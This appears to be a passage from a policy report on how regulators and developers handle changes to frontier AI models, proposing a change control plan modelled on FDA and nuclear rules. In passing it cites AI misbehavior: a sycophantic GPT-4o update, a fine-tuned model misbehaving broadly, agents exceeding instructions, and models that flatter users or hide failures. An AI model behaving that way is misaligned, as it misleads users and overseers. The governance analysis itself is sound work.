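FDA and the NRC have mostly avoided this mistake, because their basic tests depend on how a change could affect safety or the product's function. Those tests are better, but applying them takes more knowledge than counting lines. The table shows how much a developer can usually know beforehand about each kind of change. Its last column is a judgment based on the cases above and the safeguards described earlier.

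| Kind of change | Who makes it | Do the weights change? | Can it be reversed? | How predictable is the effect before testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | The developer | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept the old version; GPT-4o took about 24 hours | Fairly predictable for the behavior it targets, poorly for the rest |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer, usually on the developer's servers | Yes, in the customer's copy | Yes, by going back to the original model | Often good for the customer's task, poor outside it |
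| System prompt | The developer or a business that builds on the model | No | Yes, often within hours | Moderate for ordinary inputs, poor for hostile ones |
| Scaffolding | The developer, a customer or an outside programmer | No | Yes, but not the actions an agent has already taken | The direction is often clear, but the size of the gain is not |
| Computing effort | The developer or the user | No | Yes, almost at once | Fairly good where tests at several budgets show a steady trend |
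| Safeguards | Mainly the developer | Only if it retrains the model's refusals | Yes, on the developer's own servers | Fairly good for known attacks, poor for new ones |
| New version | The developer | Yes | Only while the old version remains available | Good for a general rise in ability, poor for particular behaviors |
| Changes to released weights | Anyone with a copy | Yes, if they fine-tune it | Not by the developer, which can't recall the copies | Poor, and the developer may never learn of the change |

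## Which rules already cover changes to frontier models?

As of December 2026, no published law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval each time it changes a frontier model. But the European Union, California, New York and the US federal government have adopted rules or voluntary arrangements that apply to some changes, and developers have their own policies. Most of these let the developer decide whether a change is important enough for them to apply.

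### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, which are finished products, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or acting as a safety component of a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

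Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

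The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the preamble, is looser. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, which is as broad as "may be increased" in the old version of section 50.59.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is the legal provision most similar to a PCCP. Under its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale can change without a new conformity assessment if the provider determined the changes at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

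The exemption differs from a PCCP in what it covers. Recital 128 describes systems that learn by "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and FDA treats automatic adaptation as the harder case. A provider that retrains its model by hand once a year does not clearly qualify. But it may not need the exemption, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment.

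A larger difference is that FDA reviews a PCCP before authorizing it, while under the AI Act the provider does its own conformity assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses. An outside body is involved mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need one. A maker of recruitment software could therefore write its own list of permitted changes, assess the list itself and rely on it for years. The Act requires documentation of how the system will stay compliant but does not prescribe acceptance criteria or a version to compare against.

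### Where the EU's line is unclear

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, worked through some difficult cases. In CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, with new data and a new video feature, the change is probably substantial. CERRE found these changes harder to classify:

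- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model each year on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

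Which rules cover a change depends partly on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define it. A broad description takes more work to assess at the start but leaves fewer later changes outside it. FDA limits this choice by refusing vague plans, but a provider that assesses its own system has no outside reviewer to do so.

Another of CERRE's examples is a hospital with four connected AI systems. One estimates the risk of surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The update is probably not a substantial modification of either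 system. A developer could cause the same problem by updating a frontier model whose answers other software uses.

A CERRE paper suggested that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI within the European Commission, could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It also warned against defining the term so broadly that it discourages improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and they would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

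### What the 2026 amendments delayed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, left the definition and the exemption unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Before those dates, providers have no high-risk requirements against which to judge a modification.

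Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives the provider of an older system a reason not to improve it, since one significant redesign would make all the requirements apply. San Onofre's designers had a similar reason to prefer steam generators that resembled the old ones.

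The amendments also strengthen the position of companies that build on someone else's model. A supplier whose AI model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide, and it can face fines if it does not. FDA's proposed master file, by contrast, would be voluntary. However, the EU duty will not apply until the delayed requirements do, and the Act does not specify how much notice of an update the agreement must guarantee.

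### General-purpose models and the one-third rule

Frontier models fall under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

CERRE notes that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. So the Commission has had to decide in another way when a changed model counts as a new one, and its method depends on who makes the change.

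A model generally stays the same model when its original developer changes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and includes everything the developer later does to it, before or after release. On this view, GPT-4o remained one model through OpenAI's five updates. The developer must assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions.

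Under this definition, products with different names or version numbers may count as one model because they come from the same pre-training run, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they do. The definition could also affect deadlines. A model first sold in the EU before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a 2026 update would seem to keep that deadline because it is legally the same model. A high-risk system, by contrast, would lose its grace period after a significant change in design.

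A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the amount of compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A large fine-tuning job of 10²³ FLOP would be 1/200 of this threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same job would be about 1/33 of that.

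The Commission wrote that few modifications may currently meet its compute threshold. It chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but called it an imperfect proxy for capabilities. The threshold would miss small fine-tuning jobs like the one that made a Qwen model misbehave on unrelated questions.

A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the modified model. Below the threshold, the original developer remains the only model provider. The original developer may also be responsible for fine-tuning that customers do on its servers, because the guidelines treat control of the weights as important in deciding who made a change.

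These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of models with systemic risk can use to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to run light evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points, which may depend on time, training compute, user access, compute used per answer or the tools available to the model. The results can lead to a full risk assessment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the full process applies before a significant update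 as well as before a new model's release.

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Besides the test results and the system prompt, three of its parts resemble a change control plan:

- the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument for the model's safety would no longer hold
- the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months
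- how future versions may differ in abilities and behavior, and what new safeguards it plans

The AI Office doesn't authorize these changes, and the descriptions can be more general than FDA would accept. But under the Code, the developer also states in advance what would make its safety argument fail, including events other than changes to the model. A PCCP largely leaves out such conditions.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the safety argument has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include more training, new tools, greater computing effort, a serious incident or better evaluation methods. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish a full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. A developer might well have to do this if it gave a model new tools for working unattended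 for days, but would rarely have to for a new tone of voice.

The developer must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". At OpenAI's 2026 release pace, few of its leading models would remain among its most capable long enough to need the six-month update.

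The "similarly safe or safer" provision allows a lighter procedure for a model that adds no material risk compared with a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, must find that it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant capability benchmarks, and must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. In effect, the provision caps dangerous abilities instead of setting a non-inferiority margin.

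A model that qualifies needs less outside scrutiny. The developer does not have to give independent evaluators the usual access after release, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the developer is also exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify the result in the Model Report. Developers release new flagship models because they are more capable, so most would not qualify. The provision is better suited to cheaper models and small revisions.

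These rules concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. So an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not trigger a new report, no matter how many people it affected.

It is also unclear when an update becomes a release. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Developers often test new versions on some of their users, as OpenAI did with that GPT-4o update. CERRE found a regulated route for such trials of high-risk systems but no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a trial with users counts as research, the public may use a changed model before the developer has finished the assessment the Code requires.

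### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version", covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

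SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so one company could use benchmark scores and another could count new training runs. A company may change its test, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

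California does not approve the model or the report, and the developer doesn't have to wait after publishing the report. But a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to reassess a model after every major fine-tuning run could therefore break the law by failing to do so.

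New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to SB 53, and both laws require developers to publish a report for a new or substantially modified model. Neither law lets a developer get a series of changes approved in advance.

### Federal measures in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

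Lawfare, a legal analysis publication, described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A developer that has seen a competitor lose 19 days of sales has a strong reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review. But under a formal licensing system, the developer would normally know what to submit, what standard to meet and how to appeal.

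No public text explains how the government treats an update to a model it has already examined. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Developers may know more from private discussions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government expects access to a new snapshot, a fine-tuned version or an old model with new tools.

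If each of the six snapshots that OpenAI put behind the name "chat-latest" between May and November had needed a separate 30-day period of access, those periods would have totaled 180 days in under seven months. But if the framework covers only the first release of each major model, the government could miss an important change made a week later.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to record their changes and let auditors check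 the records, much as NRC inspectors check 50.59 evaluations, but the published commitments do not set up such a system.

### When the companies reassess their own models

The developers' safety policies have more detailed triggers than most of these laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the policy versions that three developers had in place in November 2025. The table shows what would prompt a new risk assessment under each policy.

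| Policy | Main triggers | Fine-tuning | Scaffolding | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | A fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements | Counts toward the six months | Counts toward the six months | Matters because improvements accumulate |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a major advance in agents, a significant change in deployment, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Offering it to customers can be a trigger | Can be a trigger if it creates a much more capable agent | No fixed interval |
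| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | First external release, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance | Matters through its effect on the model | Not a separate trigger | No fixed interval |

Effective compute combines the amount of training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's six-month rule addressed gains that are hard to measure one at a time, such as those from new prompts or tools. Six months of such work was reason to test the model again, even if no one had shown that a particular prompt or tool had made it dangerous.

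OpenAI's triggers depend more on judgment. An incremental update needs a new assessment if its gain in capability is "unexpectedly" significant, which the company can find out only by running some tests on every update. Google DeepMind's policy has the same problem. Both policies work well if routine tests reliably detect the abilities that matter, but poorly if a change appears only in long tasks or with new tools.

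In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months, with further discussion when the company releases a significantly more capable model. A fixed schedule catches gradual change, including change that no single update would reveal. But at its 2026 pace, Anthropic could release around seven new models between reports six months apart.

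A company can rewrite any of these triggers, as Anthropic did. SB 53 requires the company to publish and explain the revision, but not to get anyone's agreement.

### How the rules treat a change

None of these arrangements provides for a regulator to approve a frontier developer's change plan in advance. Article 43(4) comes closest, but it concerns high-risk systems that keep learning, and providers often assess their own plans. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the rules do not use the four categories.

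| Rule | What counts as a change | Who decides | Date | Way of treating the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, unplanned change to a high-risk system | A change that affects compliance or intended purpose | The provider, subject to enforcement | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Company judgment, then a new assessment; prior approval if an outside body must assess |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Learning determined in advance | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | Same dates in practice | Plan in advance, often without outside approval |
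| EU guidelines, developer's own update | Any later development of the same model | The developer | Since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Company judgment, with continuous duties |
| EU guidelines, another company's modification | A significant change, indicated by a third of the original compute | The company that modifies the model | Same dates | Company judgment; notification if the model has systemic risk |
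| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the safety argument | The developer | For signatories, alongside the duties above | Notification, after a full assessment |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The developer, under its published test | Since 1 January 2026 | Notification to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified model | The developer | From 1 January 2027 | Notification to the public |
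| US framework for early access | Release of a leading model; updates unclear | The government and developer, in private | Since the June 2026 order | Notification in form, possibly prior approval in practice |
| White House accord | Not specified in public | The company, with an outside auditor | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Company judgment |
| Company safety policies | Gains in capability, major changes in deployment or elapsed time | The company | Versions from 2025 and 2026 | Company judgment |

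## What would a change control plan for a frontier model say?

Researchers have proposed several parts of such a plan, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, comes closest to FDA's version. It recommends that a regulator approve foundation models before sale, and that developers document and share "planned and foreseeable modifications" as part of the first risk assessment. A substantial change not on that list would trigger extra checks, such as an outside audit or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The recommendation cites FDA's change control plans as its inspiration but doesn't set tests or pass marks for the listed changes. The institute also warned that companies might underreport changes to avoid costs, as some have in aviation.

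*Certified Safe* (2024) starts from aircraft certification and describes a scheme in which the regulator would issue each approved model with a deployment card setting the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for the safety measures that must continue after release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on aviation, FDA and the NRC, and expects an AI scheme to have the "flexibility and agility" that earlier approval regimes lack. PCCPs and section 50.59 suggest that those regimes are more flexible than the paper implies. Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful about approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), partly because the regulated product is hard to define. The same problem would make it hard for a regulator to say when the product has changed.

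### Safety cases and other partial plans

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) recommends that a safety case specify which later changes it covers and which require an updated case. It could also expire, for example after two years. The developer would revise it at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak, and check its assumptions against experience. For example, if the case assumed that refusals work at a certain rate, the developer would track the actual rate.

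*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for systems that change continually. After each update, the developer argues that the system is still acceptably safe, citing a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, live measurements that stay within bounds declared in advance, and a record of who approved the release.

The comparison in this pattern requires only that the developer find no statistically significant decline, so a developer could pass by running a test too small to detect one. A non-inferiority margin, like the one for the patient monitor, avoids this problem.

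Other proposals sort changes by type or by effect. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the Future Society, would require a full risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or take it to new platforms. Minor improvements would get a simplified assessment or none. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose requiring a new evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusals, new documentation after a measurable drift in behavior, and disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter.

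*Update Opacity* (2026) describes PCCPs alongside the EU AI Act's rules on changes, which it considers a template that any AI developer could adopt voluntarily. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that PCCPs and the EU's planned changes both concern versions that don't exist yet. Because results from one trained model don't describe the next, the paper treats performance as a property of the training recipe, including how often the recipe fails.

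*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies the idea to the scaffolding of agents that assess credit. The model's weights stay fixed, the scaffolding can change only through a fixed set of edits, and a fixed rule accepts or rejects each new version. A developer could therefore document every possible version before deployment. The paper tested this design in a simulation that contained no actual model, and assessing credit is a much narrower job than a frontier model's.

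No published proposal appears to combine these parts into a complete plan for a frontier model. The plan below is original to this report and based on the device, drug and nuclear rules. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and its numbers are invented.

### What could replace the intended use?

FDA uses a device's intended use to decide what to test and which changes go too far. As the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, medical devices are not general purpose, so FDA largely assesses them in narrow contexts. A frontier developer could define its model's intended use as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", but almost any change would fit within that and no set of tests could cover it, so a plan would need other limits.

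A plan could cap dangerous capabilities, measured for example by the share of simulated cyberattacks that the model can complete. A cap limits the damage a skilled attacker could do with the model, whatever use the developer intended. But it covers only hazards that have a test, and it misses harms that require no special ability, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It also stops being useful once models exceed it, which Buhl and colleagues expect if capabilities keep growing. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards prevent harm, and the methods for showing this are less established. In some fields, Anthropic already relies on safeguards, such as the filters on Claude Fable 5.

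A floor on safeguards sets the minimum share of misuse attempts the product must block. It lets a capable model stay on sale, but it doesn't cover accidents involving well-meaning users or attacks the test didn't include. Even if the product blocks 95% of attempts, someone who tries ten independent methods will get through at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the developer also needs to detect and suspend accounts that keep trying. A filter that blocked every request would meet the floor, so the plan must also limit how many legitimate requests the product refuses.

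The closest substitute for an intended use is a list of permitted deployment settings. Each entry would specify who may use the model, with which tools and permissions, and how long it may work unattended. "A coding agent in an isolated workspace, for up to eight hours" is specific enough to test. But the list doesn't control what people do within a setting, and people can use the same chat window to write poems or ask about medication.

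The list should include the developer's own offices. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a company could evaluate a model, then train it on internal code and make it much better at working inside the company's systems. Developers can create many internal versions without a public release that would prompt a review.

These limits would work like the technical specifications in a nuclear license, which the licensee can't change on its own. They wouldn't catch a model that flatters users or hides its failures, so the plan also needs tests of how the model behaves in ordinary use. For uses such as medicine, the relevant regulator would still have to judge the finished product.

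### The plan, part by part

Suppose a developer seeks approval for a general model that it sells through a chat service, an API and a coding agent. The plan must first identify the product, including the weights, system prompt, filters, scaffolding and largest computing budget. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model version with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so anyone who recorded the code can later check for a match.

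The list of changes has to be as specific as FDA would want, so "improve the model's personality" is too vague. An acceptable entry might allow fine-tuning at most once a month to reduce flattery, using named types of data and training method. That entry would not cover a new reward signal, like the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

Under the test protocol, the developer measures dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, the largest permitted computing budget and the best available scaffolding, to approximate what an attacker could get from the model after defeating the filters. The developer also tests how well the product as sold blocks misuse and how the model behaves in each permitted setting. To prevent a slow decline, it compares each version with both the authorized version and the best version since then. For fine-tuning, it also runs the recipe several times to learn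 how often the resulting model fails.

The developer doesn't have to start again for each update. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), task definitions, reference standards and scoring procedures often remain usable after a material change, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence. Most of the work of designing the tests is therefore done for the first application.

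The plan also needs a rule that bars the developer from releasing a version if it finds an unexpected harmful behavior, even if the version meets every acceptance criterion. Drug makers already follow a similar rule under comparability protocols. Such a rule would have given more weight to the OpenAI staff who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off.

After release, the developer tracks the rate of blocked misuse, reviews a sample of conversations and reports each change to the regulator with its test results. It also repeats the full tests every six months, even if no one has noticed a change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized a rule that has a developer reassess later versions when it finds new capabilities. By the time the developer notices a jump in capabilities, its safeguards may already be inadequate.

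The plan also makes rollback a condition of approval. The developer must keep the last good version ready and be able to return all users to it within 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI took to roll back an update to GPT-4o. The developer also needs a way to stop agents in the middle of a task, since rolling back the model doesn't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Two limits in numbers

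The developer tests the model on 400 hazardous tasks and 2,000 misuse attempts. The plan has a ceiling of 30% on hazardous tasks solved and a floor of 95% on misuse blocked. To allow for chance, the developer uses the unfavorable end of a 95% confidence interval for each measure:

- The upper bound on hazardous tasks solved must be below 30%.
- The lower bound on misuse blocked must be above 95%.

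Both bounds use the approximation from the patient monitor example, with a plus sign for the upper one.

| Version | Hazardous tasks solved | Upper bound | Misuse blocked | Lower bound | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized model | 80 (20.0%) | 23.9% | 1,940 (97.0%) | 96.3% | Yes |
| Tone fine-tune, candidate A | 82 (20.5%) | 24.5% | 1,914 (95.7%) | 94.8% | No |
| Tone fine-tune, candidate B | 84 (21.0%) | 25.0% | 1,930 (96.5%) | 95.7% | Yes |
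| New agent scaffold | 108 (27.0%) | 31.4% | 1,932 (96.6%) | 95.8% | No |
| Ten times the computing effort | 127 (31.8%) | 36.3% | 1,936 (96.8%) | 96.0% | No |

Candidate A blocked more than 95% of the attempts but fails because its true blocking rate could plausibly be below 95%. The developer can release candidate B if it also passes the conduct tests. The developer must still record A's failure, because each additional candidate tested is another chance for one to pass by luck.

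The new scaffold fails in a similar way. Its measured score is below the ceiling, but 400 tasks are too few to rule out a true score above 30%. The developer could run more tasks of the same difficulty if the protocol had allowed this in advance, but it could not keep adding tasks until the scaffold passed.

The last row assumes that ten times the computing effort raises the score by 59%, the largest gain the UK AI Security Institute found in its cyberattack tests. The filters work about as well as before, but an attacker who gets past them now has a much more capable model. If a version fails a limit, the developer can still apply for approval, perhaps with stronger safeguards.

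### Eight triggers for prior approval

A list of changes can't cover what its author didn't foresee. For everything else, the plan borrows from section 50.59. The developer must get approval first if a change meets any of these triggers:

| Nuclear criterion | Version for a frontier model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent accidents | More than a minimal increase in a known type of failure | A coding agent goes beyond its instructions more often |
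| More likely equipment malfunction | More than a minimal increase in the chance that a safeguard fails | A faster filter misses more attacks |
| Worse consequences of an accident | More than a minimal increase in the harm from a known failure | An agent that makes occasional errors gains access to payments |
| Worse consequences of a malfunction | More than a minimal increase in the harm if a safeguard fails | A more capable model runs behind the same filter |
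| A different type of accident | A new kind of hazard | A chat model learns to find unknown software flaws |
| A malfunction with a different result | A safeguard can fail in a new way | Two filters come to share one classifier, so one fault disables both |
| A barrier limit exceeded or altered | A change to or breach of the ceiling, the floor or the permitted settings | The developer moves an agent out of its isolated workspace |
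| A different method of evaluation | A change in the tests, scoring, computing budget or statistics behind the approval | A new AI grader counts fewer answers as harmful |

The plan also has to define "minimal". It could borrow the nuclear industry's guide for radiation doses and let an unlisted change use up to a tenth of the gap between the authorized version's result and the limit. The gap on hazardous tasks is 10 points, so the score could rise from 20% to 21%. The developer would always measure from the authorized version, so that a series of changes couldn't use up the gap a tenth at a time.

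If an unlisted change meets none of the triggers, the developer sends the regulator its written evaluation and may proceed after 30 days unless the regulator objects. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, under which the NRC may receive only a summary up to two years later. Frontier developers have much less experience than nuclear operators with the effects of their changes, and two years covers several generations of models.

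The last two triggers would restrict what developers now do freely. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the change record for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which lists revisions to the framework's risk tiers or thresholds in March, June and July 2026. Anthropic said it made the March and June revisions mainly to better reflect its understanding of the threats, and the July one to align the document with its updated Responsible Scaling Policy. These may well all have been improvements, but if an approval depended on those thresholds, a company that could revise them without the regulator's agreement could approve its own model. The regulator would have to review such revisions quickly, or developers would keep using outdated tests to avoid the wait.

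The trigger for new hazards is the hardest to apply because an AI developer usually has to find them by experiment, whereas a nuclear engineer can often tell from a design whether a new pump could fail in a new way. This trigger therefore requires open-ended red teaming as well as fixed tests.

### Six changes sorted

Under the rules above, a change takes one of three routes. It is a planned change if it is on the list and passes its tests, and a notified change if it is unlisted but meets no trigger. Any other change needs prior approval.

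| Change | Route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune to correct the model's tone | Planned | Its purpose is narrow, the developer can reverse it, and the protocol tests behavior beyond tone |
| Urgent fix that tightens a safeguard | Notified on the day of release | Waiting would leave users exposed to a known attack |
| New agent scaffold | Prior approval here; notified if it meets no trigger | It may push the hazardous-task score above the ceiling |
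| Tenfold rise in computing effort | Prior approval | It goes beyond the budget at which the regulator saw test results |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Planned, as a service with fixed limits | The regulator can approve the controls but can't review every copy |
| New generation of model | Prior approval | Most evidence about the old model's behavior no longer applies |

The tone correction needs the full tests even though it may look minor, because the GPT-4o update also concerned personality. The correction belongs on the planned route only because the developer tests much more than tone.

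An urgent fix is exempt from the 30-day wait, for the same reason that a drug maker can add a warning before FDA approves it. The developer still runs a short set of tests before release and the full set within two weeks, because a filter written in a hurry might block legitimate requests or disable another safeguard. The exemption covers only changes that tighten a filter. Loosening one needs prior approval unless the plan already lists the change, as it might list one that reduces false alarms while keeping the filter above the floor.

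The route for a scaffold change depends on what the change adds. A tool that only lets the model write down a thought gives it no new permissions but can still make it more capable, so the developer has to measure the effect. A change that lets the agent spend money or run for days needs prior approval regardless of test scores, because it changes the permitted setting.

A rule based on training compute would miss the rise in computing effort, because that rise involves no training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI rule, in force or in draft, relies on the assumption that new capabilities come mainly from larger training runs. The developer could have avoided a separate application by testing several computing budgets at the start, including the largest it expected to offer.

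It isn't always obvious what counts as a new generation. Version numbers are unreliable, and the EU's guidelines treat everything that a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in behavior instead, which fits this plan better. A release from an old training run would then need prior approval if it behaved very differently. The plan could also treat every new pre-training run as a new generation, because a comparison of behavior can miss changes that nobody tested for.

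### Can anyone plan for the changes that matter most?

The main objection to such a plan is that nobody can specify the most important changes in advance. A developer knows it will correct its model's tone, but not which new ability will appear in the next model. The plan would provide a detailed procedure for the least worrying changes and little help with the rest.

Defenders of the plan can reply that this is its purpose. If routine changes go ahead under agreed tests, the regulator can spend its time on new models, tools and hazards. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI that government agencies use. It holds that requiring the full legal process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, so new duties should apply only to changes that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned.

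The time this would save depends on how many changes are routine. The Future Society studied 143 updates by five developers between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 61.1% could increase systemic risk. That is about 87 updates in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each developer. If they all needed prior approval, the plan would spare the regulator less than 40% of the work. But the category is broad and includes updates that only made a model more widely available. A regulator could approve some of these in advance by testing the model for wider release from the start.

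The reply is weaker when a change looks routine but isn't. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and the researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code trained them only on a narrow task. A plan that sorted changes only by description would have let both proceed without prior approval. This plan sorts changes again after testing, so an unexpected result can move a listed change to prior approval. But that works only if someone tests for the problem or notices it. Monitoring and rollback can limit the harm from problems the tests miss, if the harm is visible and reversible.

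The reply therefore holds fairly well for changes to a hosted model when the developer already measures the likely harms, but poorly for a new kind of hazard and hardly at all for released weights, which nobody can roll back.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that the model is the wrong unit to regulate, partly because developers update weights almost weekly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers rather than models or uses. A regulator would then examine a company's research, security and internal procedures as a whole, which could reveal risks that aren't visible in any single update.

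These approaches can work together. FDA already requires device makers to have a sound quality system before it trusts them with a change plan, and an AI regulator could likewise offer plans only to developers whose testing and records it had inspected. But inspecting the company can't replace testing its products. The steam generators at San Onofre failed even though Southern California Edison had followed an established procedure.

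### Who answers for a customer's changes?

Customers can change a model in ways its developer never sees. A sensible rule is to hold each company responsible for the changes it can test and reverse.

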